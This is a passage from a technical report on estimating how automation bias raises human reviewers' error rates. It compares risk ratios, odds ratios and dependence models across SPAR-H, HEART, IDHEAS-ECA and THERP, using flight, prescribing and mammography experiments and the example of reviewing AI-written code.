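When unaided errors are rare, the choice of scale can therefore matter more than the choice of study. Both ratios assume that whatever makes unaided errors rare also protects a reviewer who has seen wrong output. This is plausible if a workplace routine forces people to look at the evidence whatever the aid shows, but not if errors are rare only because the evidence is easy to read, since that doesn't help a reviewer who never looks at it. Skitka attributed her students' errors to a failure to check the gauges, which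 favours using the share s.

Experiments that measured the effect at two different base probabilities offer a limited test. The prescribing rates below are for wrongly leaving out a safe medicine, in scenarios without interruptions:

| Task | Errors without the aid | Errors with a faulty aid | Risk ratio | Odds ratio | Risk difference | Share s |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prescribing, simple cases | 3% | 69% | 21 | 65 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
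| Prescribing, complex cases | 13% | 64% | 5.1 | 13 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Puzzles, with incentives and feedback | 36% | 55% | 1.5 | 2.1 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Puzzles, without them | 58% | 69% | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.12 | 0.28 |

In both pairs, s changes least. The puzzle experiment with a time limit is slight evidence the other way, because the odds ratio barely changed (3.4 without the limit and 3.5 with it) while s rose from 0.57 to 0.63. But that experiment compared people who chose to use the chatbot with everyone's unaided answers. The value of s also varies by task, and is about twice as large for prescribing as for the puzzles in the table. The evidence is weakest at low base probabilities, where the scales differ most, because no experiment here has a base probability below 3%.

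When the base probability is low, an analyst should calculate the result twice, once with the odds ratio and once with s. If the two results lead to different conclusions in the risk assessment, reporting a single multiplier would hide the main uncertainty.

### Why 1.26 and 13.6 need not conflict

A risk ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the base probability. That maximum was 33 in the flight experiment but about 2.4 in the four medical experiments that Goddard pooled, so the pooled ratio of 1.26 is a larger effect than it looks.

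If the flight experiment's odds ratio of 22 had applied to the physicians in the electrocardiogram study, their error rate would have risen from 43% to 94%, a risk ratio of only 2.2. The lower ceiling set by the physicians' higher base probability therefore explains most, but not all, of the gap between the flight experiment's risk ratio of 13.6 and the 1.19 from Tsai's results. The wrong interpretations also misled the physicians less than the monitor misled the students, with an odds ratio of 1.4 compared with 22 and a share of 0.15 compared with 0.39.

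### Repeated measurements and the interval

Repeated decisions by one person are not independent, as with the physicians in Tsai's study, and accounting for this widens the confidence interval for the commission error rate in Skitka's study. Her 39 students made errors in 65% of 234 decisions. Treating those decisions as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 59% to 71%. Using one score per student gives 56% to 75%, based on a chart in her report that shows how many students made each number of errors.

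Without such a chart, an analyst can use the spread between people. In Skitka's second experiment, crews missed 1.85 events on average, with a standard deviation of 1.81. If errors on each event were independent, the standard deviation would be about 1.13. The variance (the standard deviation squared) was therefore about 2.6 times as large as independence implies, and the standard error (the typical error of the average) was about 1.6 times as large.

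The same correction changes the interval for the risk ratio. For counts of a errors in n decisions with the aid and c errors in m decisions without it, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is roughly

√(1/a − 1/n + 1/c − 1/m)

With 95 of 234 and 7 of 240, the standard error of the log ratio is 0.38, which gives an interval of about 6 to 29 around the ratio of 13.6. Multiplying the standard error by 1.6 to account for clustering widens the interval to about 4 to 45. This correction is approximate because the estimate of clustering comes from a different experiment, and the standard error formula is rough with only seven unaided errors.

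If the same people work both with and without the aid, differences in their ability partly cancel out of the comparison, so treating the two sets of decisions as independent may make the interval too wide. The best approach then is to calculate the difference for each person, or to resample people from the original data, keeping each person's decisions together.

The analyst must then allow for the move to a new setting. One way is to state how far the true effect there might differ from the study's and combine the two uncertainties. On the logarithmic scale, the squares of the standard errors add:

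total standard error = √(study² + transfer²)

Suppose the analyst is 95% confident that the workplace's odds ratio lies within a factor of three of the experiment's. The transfer standard error is then ln(3)/1.96, or 0.56. With the clustering correction, the odds ratio of 22 has a standard error of about 0.65, so the total standard error is 0.86. At a base probability of 0.001, the prediction is 0.022, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.11. Even this interval excludes the 0.39 that follows from s, because it covers uncertainty about the size of the odds ratio but not about whether the odds ratio is the right scale.

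### Pooling studies and predicting a new one

The factor of three was an assumption, and several studies together can show whether it is reasonable. A *random-effects* analysis pools the logarithms of their ratios and estimates τ, the standard deviation of the true effects across studies.

The confidence interval around a pooled ratio describes uncertainty about the average effect. An analyst needs to know the effect in one particular workplace, which may be far from average even if the average is precise. A *prediction interval* covers this:

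log of pooled ratio ± t × √(standard error² + τ²)

Here t is a value that is larger when there are fewer studies. For Goddard's four experiments, the usual estimate of τ is zero, but t is 4.3, so the prediction interval around 1.26 runs from 0.95 to 1.67, wider than the confidence interval of 1.11 to 1.44. The prediction interval is still probably too narrow for most uses, because real differences between studies can easily go undetected with only four.

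A rougher calculation combines results from different tasks. The odds ratios compared with unaided work (or, in one case, handwritten orders) are about 22 in the flight experiment, 11 for the icing display, between 1.4 and 2.9 in Goddard's four experiments, 3.6 and 22 for the two prescribing errors, and 1.8 in the first puzzle experiment. Averaging them on the logarithmic scale gives an odds ratio of about 4.3. If a new task came from the same population of tasks, the 95% prediction interval for its odds ratio would be roughly 0.3 to 65.

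This calculation ignores differences in the studies' precision and counts the prescribing students twice. The lower end of the range is so low because nine scattered results are a weak basis for predicting a tenth result, not because a faulty aid might plausibly prevent errors. The scatter corresponds to a factor of about nine in either direction, so an allowance of three is defensible only when the workplace closely resembles the experiment. An analyst does better to use the two or three most similar studies than to pool them all, because the pooled average doesn't describe any actual task.

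### Results without two usable error rates

Some papers report only a *standardised mean difference*, d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If a failure means scoring beyond some threshold, and both groups' scores have roughly bell-shaped distributions with the same spread, then

odds ratio ≈ e^(1.81·d)

A d of 0.5 therefore corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2.5. Skitka's data give both measures, so they can be used to check the formula. Dividing the difference of 2.26 misses by the standard deviation of 1.51 gives a d of 1.50, which converts to an odds ratio of 15, but the odds ratio calculated directly from the data is 22. The formula is inaccurate here because nearly all the unaided students scored zero, so the two groups did not have the same spread.

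*Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, a draft NRC compilation of error data by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, does not convert such differences into multipliers and uses them only to compare the relative strength of conditions. An analyst must also check the sign of each difference. In the entry on workplace noise, a footnote defines negative values as fewer errors with noise, but the text treats the same values as evidence that noise does harm. Response times and confidence ratings need even more caution, since slower or less confident people do not necessarily make more errors.

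A group with no errors also causes difficulty. If 12 of 40 people err with an aid and none of 40 err without it, the risk ratio is infinite. A common remedy adds 0.5 to every cell of the table, which gives a ratio of 25, but adding 0.1 would give 121, so the result depends heavily on an arbitrary choice. A better approach is to estimate how high the unaided rate could be. Zero errors in n independent trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3/n, which is 0.075 here. Taking the aided rate of 0.30 as exact, the ratio is probably at least 4, and the data give no upper limit. The risk difference of 0.30 and the share s need no correction.

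A rate based on a single error tells us little about the true rate. For example, one rate in the compilation by Xing and colleagues, for nuclear operators' decisions in unusual simulator scenarios, is 1 failure in 92. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.03% to 6%, so a multiplier that divides by this rate could be wrong by a factor of several in either direction.

A commission error rate can be used directly as h2 even when there is no unaided rate to compare it with, as in the flight experiment. If a calculation tool accepts only multipliers, an analyst can divide h2 by the workplace's base probability to get one. The flight experiment's 65% gives a multiplier of 65 at a base probability of 0.01 and 650 at 0.001. This multiplier is only a way to enter h2 into the tool and should not be reused with a different base probability.

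Sometimes people do take the same wrong action unaided, which allows a comparison. The medical students, for example, left out a safe medicine in 7% of scenarios without alerts. The equivalent in the flight task would be how often unaided students pressed a button when nothing had happened, which Skitka does not report.

### How the NRC derived its weights

The nearest precedent for this whole procedure is the NRC's work on IDHEAS-ECA, a method for estimating human error in events at nuclear power plants. Xing and colleagues describe how NRC staff collected error rates from nuclear simulators, maintenance records, aviation, medicine and psychology experiments, then sorted them by the kind of mental failure and by performance-shaping factor. The method has 20 factors. For 17 of them, the staff calculated a *weight*:

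weight = error rate with the factor / error rate without the factor

The multiplier is a risk ratio, which is the error rate with a factor present divided by the error rate without it. In one experiment, people following a sequence of steps lost their place 2% of the time without an interruption, 4% after a 3-second interruption, 10% after a 13-second one and 14% after a 22-second one. Dividing the last three rates by 2% gives multipliers of 2, 5 and 7.

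Few studies isolate a single factor. The staff made initial estimates from those that did, then used them to separate the effects in studies that mixed several factors. They repeated the process until the averages represented the available data. When a task required both understanding and decision-making and the study did not show which had failed, they assigned half of the error rate to each. They did this by hand because they had too little data for a statistical model with so many unknowns to give stable answers.

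The staff also used judgement to rank their sources, giving priority to data from nuclear plants and simulators, then to operational data from other industries, and then to laboratory experiments. Where studies showed that a factor harmed performance but did not yield error rates, the staff assigned a weight of 1.1 or 1.2. A weight this low can therefore mean either that a factor has a small effect or that nobody has measured its effect in a usable form. The staff also adjusted some values within their uncertainty ranges to agree with earlier expert estimates. The draft states that nobody has independently verified its data points and advises practitioners to check them before using them.

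The ceiling on risk ratios also affects the weights. In a mental arithmetic experiment, background speech raised the error rate from 27% to 40%, a ratio of 1.5 that could not have exceeded 3.7. The interruption experiment, with its 2% baseline, could have produced a ratio of up to 50. The compilation puts both results on the same scale as risk ratios, so part of the difference between two factors' weights may come from the difficulty of the experimental tasks.

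Automation bias is not among the 20 factors. The closest is probably how transparent systems and instruments are to their users, for which Xing and colleagues found few studies with error rates. In one, air traffic controllers used an automated adviser to resolve conflicts between aircraft, and their error rate roughly doubled without a display that made its advice transparent. That ratio measures the effect of the display, not the harm done by wrong advice.

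The remaining three factors are the familiarity of the situation, the complexity of the task, and the completeness and reliability of information. The NRC staff judged that each of these can move the error probability from near zero to near one by itself, so the method uses their error rates to set the base probability instead of converting those rates into weights. The data for unreliable information include the icing experiment's 73.6% as an error rate, whereas the 2018 slides had converted it into a factor of 9.

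Wrong output from an aid is a form of unreliable information, so this precedent supports using a measured h2 in place of the base probability when a good measurement exists. That avoids having to choose a scale, but the result then also reflects all the other conditions of the experiment, including the time pressure on the pilots. Baweja and colleagues, whom the NRC commissioned to examine the basis for the distinction, found nothing comparable in the other methods they reviewed and recommended collecting more data to justify it.

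## Entering the multiplier in established human reliability methods

The NRC staff derived their weights for one formula. Other methods combine factors differently, so the same multiplier can give a different error probability. The examples below use an invented multiplier of five in three methods, with a base error probability of 0.01. The multiplier means that automation bias makes an error five times as likely when the aid's output is wrong.

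### SPAR-H

SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk Human Reliability Analysis) is a worksheet method that Idaho National Laboratory developed for the NRC. It divides a task into *diagnosis*, which covers all the thinking from interpreting information to deciding to act, and *action*, such as pressing a button. The base probability is 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. The analyst then rates eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics, fitness for duty, and work processes. Each rating has a multiplier, which is 1 under ordinary conditions:

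HEP = base probability × m1 × m2 × … × m8

For a task with both parts, Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, tell analysts to calculate the two probabilities separately and add them. Reading a code change and judging it is diagnosis, and clicking "reject" is action. Automation bias affects the judgement, so the multiplier belongs only in the first part:

0.01 × 5 + 0.001 = 0.051

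None of the eight factors is reliance on automation. The closest is ergonomics, which includes the quality of software and displays. Its worst rating, "missing/misleading", applies to inaccurate instruments and has a multiplier of 50 in the method's 2005 manual. An analyst who treats a wrong AI answer as a misleading instrument would get an error probability of 0.01 × 50 = 0.5, between the flight experiment's error rates of 41% for omissions and 65% for commissions. The match is probably luck, since the rating also covers instruments that operators have learned to ignore. Two smaller parts of automation bias come under fitness for duty, where Whaley and colleagues mention overconfidence and a typical drop in performance after about 30 minutes of continuous monitoring.

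To keep the result below 1, SPAR-H has a correction in which p is the base probability and m is the product of all the multipliers:

HEP = p·m / (p(m − 1) + 1)

The probability of success is then

1 − HEP = (1 − p) / (p(m − 1) + 1)

and dividing the first line by the second gives

HEP / (1 − HEP) = m × p / (1 − p)

The correction therefore multiplies the odds of an error by m. An odds ratio from an experiment can be entered directly as m, and the result matches the odds-ratio prediction in the previous section. For the diagnosis part, an odds ratio of 5 gives an error probability of 0.048. Without the correction, m must be a risk ratio.

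SPAR-H documents give different rules for when to use the correction. The worksheets in the 2005 manual require it when three or more factors are adverse, whereas Whaley and colleagues use it only when the calculated error probability exceeds 1. Under the second rule, slightly worse conditions can appear to halve the risk. With a base probability of 0.01, a combined multiplier of 99 gives an error probability of 0.99, but a multiplier of 101 gives 1.01, which the correction reduces to about 0.50. An analyst who enters an odds ratio can avoid this by always using the correction, even if automation bias is the only adverse factor, and can record the departure from the published rules.

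### HEART

HEART (the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique), which Jeremy Williams introduced in 1986, starts from nine generic types of task, each with its own base probability. It adjusts them for up to 38 *error-producing conditions*, whose multipliers range from 1.02 to 17. These multipliers are maximum effects. The analyst judges what proportion of each applies, from 0 to 1:

effect = (maximum multiplier − 1) × proportion + 1

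HEP = base probability × effect 1 × effect 2 × …

Baweja and colleagues describe the proportion as essentially the likelihood that the condition is present, while practitioners commonly treat it as the strength of the condition. Both readings give the same average multiplier. If a condition that multiplies errors by 5 is present half the time, the average multiplier is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3, and the condition at half strength also gives (5 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 3.

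Williams's original list has no condition for reliance on automation. Two of its conditions describe part of the problem: a mismatch between perceived and real risk (maximum multiplier 4) and a lack of varied information for checking whether something is true (maximum multiplier 2.5). Only one of the nine task types explicitly includes automation. In that task, a person responds to a system command with the help of an automated system that interprets the situation accurately. Its base error probability, 0.00002, resembles h1, the reviewer's error probability when the aid is right, but HEART has no matching task for an aid that is wrong.

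The analyst would have to add a condition. With a maximum multiplier of 5 and a base probability of 0.01, the adjusted probability is 0.05 at full strength (a proportion of 1) and 0.03 at half strength (0.5). A ratio from an experiment is an average under the experiment's conditions, not a maximum, so a workplace that closely resembles the experiment needs a proportion of 1. Choosing 0.5 because the bias there seems "moderate" would reduce a ratio that already reflects a moderate effect.

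HEART also has a base probability of 0.16 for complex tasks that demand a high level of understanding and skill, a category that may fit code review better. Multiplying 0.16 by 5 gives 0.8, and one more condition that doubles errors would bring the result to 1.6, above the maximum possible probability of 1.

### IDHEAS-ECA

IDHEAS-ECA combines its 20 factors in two stages. The three that set the base probability (reliability of information, familiarity and complexity) supply b1, b2 and b3, and the other 17 have weights w1, w2 and so on. Baweja and colleagues give the formula for one kind of mental failure, which in simpler notation is

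HEP = [1 − (1 − b1)(1 − b2)(1 − b3)] × [1 + (w1 − 1) + (w2 − 1) + …] / r

where r allows for the chance of recovering from the error. The analyst repeats this for each kind of failure and combines the results.

An analyst could add automation bias, which the method lacks, as another weight. A weight of 5 with a base probability of 0.01 and no recovery gives 0.05, as in the other methods. The differences appear when a second factor doubles the probability of error:

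| Method | Automation bias alone | With the second factor |
|---|---:|---:|
| SPAR-H diagnosis, ordinary product | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| SPAR-H diagnosis, with the correction | 0.048 | 0.092 |
| HEART, both at full strength | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| HEART, automation bias at half strength | 0.030 | 0.060 |
| IDHEAS-ECA | 0.050 | 0.060 |

IDHEAS-ECA gives 0.06 because it adds the increases (4 for automation bias and 1 for the second factor) instead of multiplying 5 by 2.

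The alternative is to treat wrong output as unreliable information, which is one of the three base factors. Suppose that p is the base probability from the task's complexity and s is the share of otherwise right decisions that wrong output turns wrong. The first bracket of the formula then becomes

1 − (1 − p)(1 − s) = p + (1 − p)·s

This is the previous section's formula for h2. With the flight experiment's s of 0.39 and a p of 0.01, h2 is about 0.40. Entering the same experiment's risk ratio of 13.6 as a weight gives only 0.14. Where an analyst enters a result in IDHEAS-ECA can therefore affect h2 as much as the result does.

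### Counting the same condition twice

Whaley and colleagues warn that one influence can easily affect several ratings. A complex action takes longer, so an analyst may rate both complexity and available time as adverse. They advise rating both as adverse only if each factor independently makes errors more likely. If a crew's main difficulty is that it has five minutes to act, the analyst should rate only time as adverse.

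Automation bias overlaps with many of the existing factors because some of them help cause it. An analyst who rates a wrong AI answer as a misleading display and also adds a multiplier for automation bias counts the wrong answer twice. In SPAR-H, the combined multiplier would be 50 × 5 = 250, and the error probability would be 0.72 even with the correction.

The experiment behind the multiplier creates other overlaps. Skitka's students had to steer with a joystick while they watched the gauges, so her risk ratio already includes the effect of a heavy workload. SPAR-H counts excessive workload as a form of stress, so an analyst who uses her ratio and also rates stress as high may count the workload twice. An analyst who also rates training as low may count that twice too, since her students had ten minutes of practice.

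A simple check is to list the conditions in the source experiment and leave out any factor that describes the same thing, unless the workplace is clearly worse. Another is to ask whether the condition would cause errors without the aid. Time pressure would, as it did for people who solved Shaw and Nave's puzzles alone. A one-click button for approving an AI's work might cause errors only because people trust the AI, in which case its effect should be counted only in the automation-bias multiplier.

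If neither check settles the matter, the analyst can calculate the result with and without the disputed factor and report both. An experiment that tests each condition separately and then both together is better still.

Few methods account for overlap between factors in their formulas. Groth (2009) observed in her doctoral dissertation that almost every set of performance-shaping factors contains factors that depend on one another. She proposed modeling these relationships causally rather than adjusting the multipliers further. Takao, Takeda and Kitada (2022) examine the problem for SPAR-H's eight factors in *Impact of Correlation between Performance Shaping Factors on Their Multipliers*. SPAR-H also adjusts separately for dependence between failures, using an approach adapted from an older method called THERP. Such adjustments can also cause double counting, because a multiplier measured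 after the automation has given wrong output already includes some of that dependence.

### Whether combined factors multiply or add

Even factors that do not overlap may not combine as a method's formula implies. Baweja and colleagues reviewed the evidence for the NRC and interviewed eight specialists, most of whom had developed such methods. The developers generally said that they multiplied factors out of historical convention, not for any strong mathematical reason. Multiplying also tends to give higher, and so more cautious, estimates. However, the experiments in the review, which studied combinations such as heat and noise, generally found that the effects added up, and very rarely found a combined effect greater than the sum.

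Baweja and colleagues conclude that adding the effects of factors is appropriate if the factors are independent, and that multiplying them may be appropriate if they interact. But effects also multiply when factors are independent in the sense that neither changes the other's ratio. For example, if time pressure doubles errors whether or not the aid is wrong, and a wrong aid triples them whether or not time is short, the two together increase errors sixfold. They also class an older method, SLIM, as additive because it adds up weighted ratings. But SLIM converts that sum into the logarithm of the error probability, so each factor in effect multiplies the probability.

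Adding can also produce invalid probabilities. In a simulation by Baweja and colleagues, IDHEAS-ECA's formula gave results above 1 in about 1% to nearly 50% of scenarios, depending on the kind of mental failure.

Three experiments described earlier measured a faulty aid and another condition both separately and together, so they can test the formulas directly. The first two rows use Shaw and Nave's puzzles, and the third uses Lyell's prescribing scenarios without interruptions. Each prediction combines the two separate effects, and all the figures are error rates in per cent:

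| Conditions combined | Observed | Ratios multiplied | Increases added | Odds multiplied | Base factors combined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Time limit and faulty chatbot | 87.9 | 101.0 | 93.9 | 87.7 | 85.8 |
| Incentives with feedback and faulty chatbot | 54.5 | 43.1 | 47.5 | 48.1 | 53.5 |
| Complex case and false alert | 64.2 | 259 | 78.3 | 90.3 | 72.1 |

HEART and the ordinary SPAR-H formula multiply ratios, while SPAR-H's correction multiplies odds. IDHEAS-ECA adds the increases from its weights and uses the formula in the last column for its base factors.

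Multiplying ratios gave the worst prediction in all three cases. The formula for base factors came closest in two and was within 2.1 percentage points in the third. This favours treating wrong output as unreliable information rather than as another multiplier, but there are only three comparisons, and the earlier cautions about the time-limit and prescribing results still apply. None of the experiments had a base probability near the 0.01 that SPAR-H uses for diagnosis.

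### Proposals to extend the methods to AI

Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024), in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, consider where AI could fit among existing factors. An analyst could include it under the human-machine interface, task complexity or operator training. If people came to treat an AI system more like a person than like software, it could also come under teamwork, although this seemed like science fiction to them at the time. They point out that the values for these factors, such as the multiplier of 50 for a misleading display, were not set with AI in mind. They would prefer new task types and factors but do not supply values for them.

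They also identify a difficulty that a new multiplier would not solve. An analysis can go out of date if the AI system continues to learn, and a reviewer's habits may change as the system improves. They expect analysts to be too optimistic about people who rarely have to intervene but must still take control when something goes wrong.

In *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents*, Jafarli and Al-Douri calculate error probabilities by applying a newer method, Phoenix, to the 2019 crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. A faulty sensor had caused the aircraft's automatic trim software to push the nose down repeatedly. Jafarli and Al-Douri set out the tasks the crew needed to perform, identified 13 failures, and used a *Bayesian network*, a diagram that shows how the probability of one event depends on others, to link these failures to causes such as stress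 and poor training. For the task of holding the control column, high stress and reduced attention raised the probability of one kind of error from 0.00029 to 0.0008, a factor of about 2.8.

The base probabilities and multipliers behind that factor come from Levine's 2025 work, not from measurements of the crash, and a single accident could not show whether they are right. The case is also a poor model of automation bias, because the pilots were fighting the software rather than accepting its advice. Jafarli and Al-Douri leave failures of AI systems to future work.

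An analyst who wants measured values for AI must therefore take them from experiments like those in the earlier sections.

### Multipliers that rest on judgement

SPAR-H's history gives some support to the objection that these formulas make guesses look like measurements. Boring and Blackman (2007) wrote *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* to document their origins, because the manual, published two years earlier, did not explain them clearly. Most of the multipliers can be traced to THERP, a handbook from 1983. Several of the developers whom Baweja and colleagues interviewed wanted less emphasis on the numbers. They took a calculated error probability above 1, which is impossible, to mean that an error was very likely and that someone should improve the working conditions.

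People who rely on human review make assumptions about its reliability anyway, and a written multiplier lets others inspect those assumptions. In the example from the first section, an AI system produces 20 seriously flawed code changes and the base probability of missing one is 0.01. Suppose the organisation can tolerate missing two of them on average. The expected number missed is 20 × 0.01 × the multiplier, so the review is good enough if the multiplier is no higher than 10. If someone thinks a multiplier of 5 is too low, their disagreement affects the decision only if they think it should be above 10.

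This is a good reply to the charge that the numbers are arbitrary, but it doesn't make them accurate. The base probability of 0.01 in this example is also a judgement, and if it were 0.05, the highest acceptable multiplier would be 2. The written figures do provide a testable prediction. A base probability of 0.01 and a multiplier of 5 imply that reviewers miss about one flaw in 20. If they miss half, at least one of the two numbers is wrong for that workplace, even if many earlier analyses have used it.

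## Treating the reviewer's error as dependent on the aid's error

The main alternative to a multiplier is to estimate directly how often the reviewer errs when the aid has erred (h2). The probability that both fail is then q·h2, where q is the aid's failure probability.

Replacing h2 with an error rate from another setting can greatly underestimate how often flawed work is approved. Suppose an AI system puts a serious flaw into 2% of its code changes, and reviewers miss 20% of those flaws. One in every 250 changes will then be both flawed and approved. Using the 1% rate at which the same reviewers miss flaws in their colleagues' code would give an estimate of one in 5,000.

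Reviewers could miss more of the AI's flaws because of *reliance* or *shared difficulty*. Reliance, which is automation bias, means that reviewers check less, or doubt themselves more, because the AI has produced an answer. Shared difficulty, which is not automation bias, means that the flaws the AI leaves behind are the ones anybody would find hard to see.

### THERP's levels of dependence

Nuclear engineers met the same problem when one human error followed another. THERP (the Technique for Human Error-Rate Prediction), the method in the 1983 *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, deals with it through five levels of dependence. Hamza, in *Causal Framework for Modeling Dependencies of Human Failure Events* (2024), gives the formulas. N is the probability of the second error taken alone, and each formula gives its probability once the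 first error has happened:

| Dependence | Probability of the second error | If N = 0.03 | If N = 0.001 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Zero | N | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |

THERP's formulas describe people, but an analyst can substitute the aid's error for the first person's. In the flight experiment, students without the monitor missed 3% of the events that it failed to announce, so N is 0.03. Students with the monitor missed 41% of them, which is between the values the formulas give for moderate and high dependence.

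All the formulas have the form N + (1 − N)·s, with s equal to 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. This is the earlier formula for h2, in which s is the share of otherwise right decisions that become wrong because the aid's output is wrong. Any experiment that yields s can therefore be placed on THERP's scale. The electrocardiogram study, with an s of 0.15, is close to moderate dependence. The puzzles with a faulty chatbot (about 0.28) fall between moderate and high, and the false prescribing alerts (0.59 to 0.68) are above high.

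The levels come from judgement. According to Hamza, THERP's developers chose the formulas to cover about 5%, 15% and 50% of the distance from independence to certain failure. They also believed that dependent behaviour differs substantially from independent behaviour, which is why the results hardly change once N is below 0.01. For a careful reviewer with an N of 0.001, even low dependence multiplies the error probability by 51, to 0.051, whereas a multiplier of five would give only 0.005.

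### Checking another person's work

THERP's values for one person checking another depend on who checks whom. In Hamza's example, a shift supervisor checks an operator in a newly formed crew. Low dependence is reasonable there because the two have little confidence in each other yet. An operator who checks the supervisor may have high dependence, since people avoid questioning their superiors, especially under stress. If each would miss 1% of errors when checking independently, then at these levels of dependence the supervisor misses about 6% of the operator's errors and the operator misses about 50% of the supervisor's.

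A reviewer who thinks the AI is more capable than she is is more like the operator. High dependence is therefore a defensible starting value for h2 when nobody has measured it, and the 41% from the flight experiment is not far below that value.

*Checking is important for everyday life but can be critical* (2024), an article by the consultancy Human Reliability, distinguishes independent double checking, in which two people verify something separately, from primed checking, in which one passes information to the other. Someone who reads an AI's conclusion before looking at the evidence is doing primed checking, which can lead to confirmation bias and reduce error detection.

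Adding reviewers helps less than multiplying their error rates suggests. In *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, Whaley and Kelly (2012) explain a rule, adapted from THERP, that dependence is at least moderate for a second checker and at least high for a third or fourth, unless the analyst can justify less. If one reviewer misses 30% of an AI's flaws and a second would miss 5% on her own, both would miss 1.5% of the flaws if their failures were independent. With moderate dependence, the second reviewer misses 19% of what the first one missed, so both miss 5.6% of the flaws. Whaley and Kelly limit the rule to checkers who stand at the operator's shoulder and whose relationship with the operator matters, for example because they trust each other and use no checklist.

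They also argue that dependence between larger tasks comes from a persistent misunderstanding of the situation. A slip of the hand does not make an operator's next error more likely, but a misunderstanding does until new information corrects it. In their example, operators at a shut-down reactor might disbelieve instruments that show falling coolant. Once the coolant level falls far enough, the pumps begin to malfunction and set off alarms. These are hard to dismiss, so Whaley and Kelly assign zero dependence to the operators' next task. A failing test could similarly correct a code reviewer's misunderstanding when the AI's explanation has misled them, provided that the AI did not also write the test from the same misunderstanding.

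### Cases that are hard for both the aid and the reader

THERP's levels do not show why the second error becomes more likely. The researchers who studied computer-aided mammography built models that do, starting from the observation that some X-rays are harder to read than others. Strigini and colleagues wrote the probability that a computer and a reader both overlook a cancer, when each examines the X-ray separately, as

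P(both miss) = P(computer misses) × P(reader misses) + covariance

The *covariance* is positive if the computer and readers tend to miss the same cancers, and negative if each tends to detect the cancers that the other misses. A computer that is mediocre on most cancers could therefore be very useful if it found the ones that people overlook.

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, provide data for such a calculation. They reanalysed a study in which 50 professionals each read 180 mammograms twice, once with the computer's marks and once without. Sixty of the patients had cancer. The researchers called a cancer difficult if at least half of the readers missed it without the computer:

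| | 45 easy cancers | 15 difficult cancers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Missed by the computer | 18% | 73% |
| Missed by 44 of the readers, working without it | 10% | 71% |

The computer missed 32% of the 60 cancers and these readers missed 25%, so if their failures were independent, both would miss 8%. Multiplying the two miss rates within each column and then averaging the products gives 14%. The difference of 6 percentage points is the covariance, and none of it comes from reliance, because the readers had not seen the computer's marks. These figures are approximate, partly because the paper reports 19 cancers missed by the computer in one place and 15 in another.

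Shared difficulty also makes h2 depend on the mix of cases. Strigini and colleagues illustrate their model with invented but realistic rates for readers who have the computer's help:

| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Computer misses | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses after the computer misses | 18% | 90% |
| Reader misses after the computer succeeds | 14% | 40% |

If 20% of the cancers in a trial are difficult, these rates give an overall h2 of 0.61. If only 10% are difficult in clinical practice, h2 falls to 0.46, although readers behave as before on each type of cancer. An organisation that uses an h2 measured elsewhere therefore has to check whether its own cases are equally difficult.

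The same model shows where a better computer would help. At the 10% mix, readers miss 18.9% of all cancers. Cutting the computer's misses on easy cancers by 90% would reduce this only to 18.7%, because readers catch most of those cancers anyway. The same improvement on the much rarer difficult cancers would reduce it to 17.1%. Even with a perfect computer, readers would miss 16.6%. These predictions assume that readers do not become less attentive as the computer improves.

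### Readers whom the aid helped and hindered

The original mammography study found no significant average effect of the computer, but Povyakalo and colleagues estimated how much it helped some readers and hindered others. With the computer, the 44 readers who were less good at telling cancers from healthy cases recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the easy cancers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), while the six best readers recalled 14.5 points fewer of the difficult ones (3.4 to 25.7). Those six missed about 60% of the difficult cancers without the computer and about 74% with it, a risk ratio of 1.24.

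The harm to the best readers is less certain than its interval suggests. Povyakalo and colleagues drew the boundaries between groups after looking at the results, and described the analysis as exploratory. They also picked the six best readers by their scores without the computer, and those scores probably included some luck. The six recalled 40% of the difficult cancers unaided, while the other 44 readers recalled 29%. If the six had performed like the others on their second set of readings, their rate would have dropped by 11 percentage points without any effect from the computer. The researchers doubted that luck mattered much because the correlation between readers' overall skill and the share of cancers they recalled was not significant, but it missed significance only narrowly (p = 0.08).

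Reliance should do the most harm where the computer failed to mark the cancer. When the researchers looked at those cancers separately, they found no significant effect. Better evidence comes from two follow-up studies they summarise. Both used sets of X-rays in which the computer had marked many cancers wrongly, and radiologists recalled significantly fewer cancers with the computer than without it.

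### Telling reliance from shared difficulty

Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2026), in *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*, draw a similar distinction for crews in nuclear plants. Two tasks may fail together because both rely on the same confusing procedure. Alternatively, failing at one task may change the conditions for the next, for example by leaving the crew with more stress and less time. Cheng and colleagues object that preset dependence levels often leave the mechanism out, and they model it explicitly. For a shared cause with possible states z, their formula is

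P(B fails | A fails) = sum over z of P(B fails | z) × P(z | A fails)

where the vertical bar means "given that". In the mammography data, z is whether the cancer is easy or difficult. Only 25% of all the cancers were difficult, but 58% of those that the computer missed were. Readers without the computer would therefore miss

0.42 × 0.10 + 0.58 × 0.71 ≈ 0.45

of the cancers that the computer misses. The same calculation gives 0.16 for those it marks correctly. The risk ratio is 2.8, and it would appear even if nobody ever looked at the computer's output.

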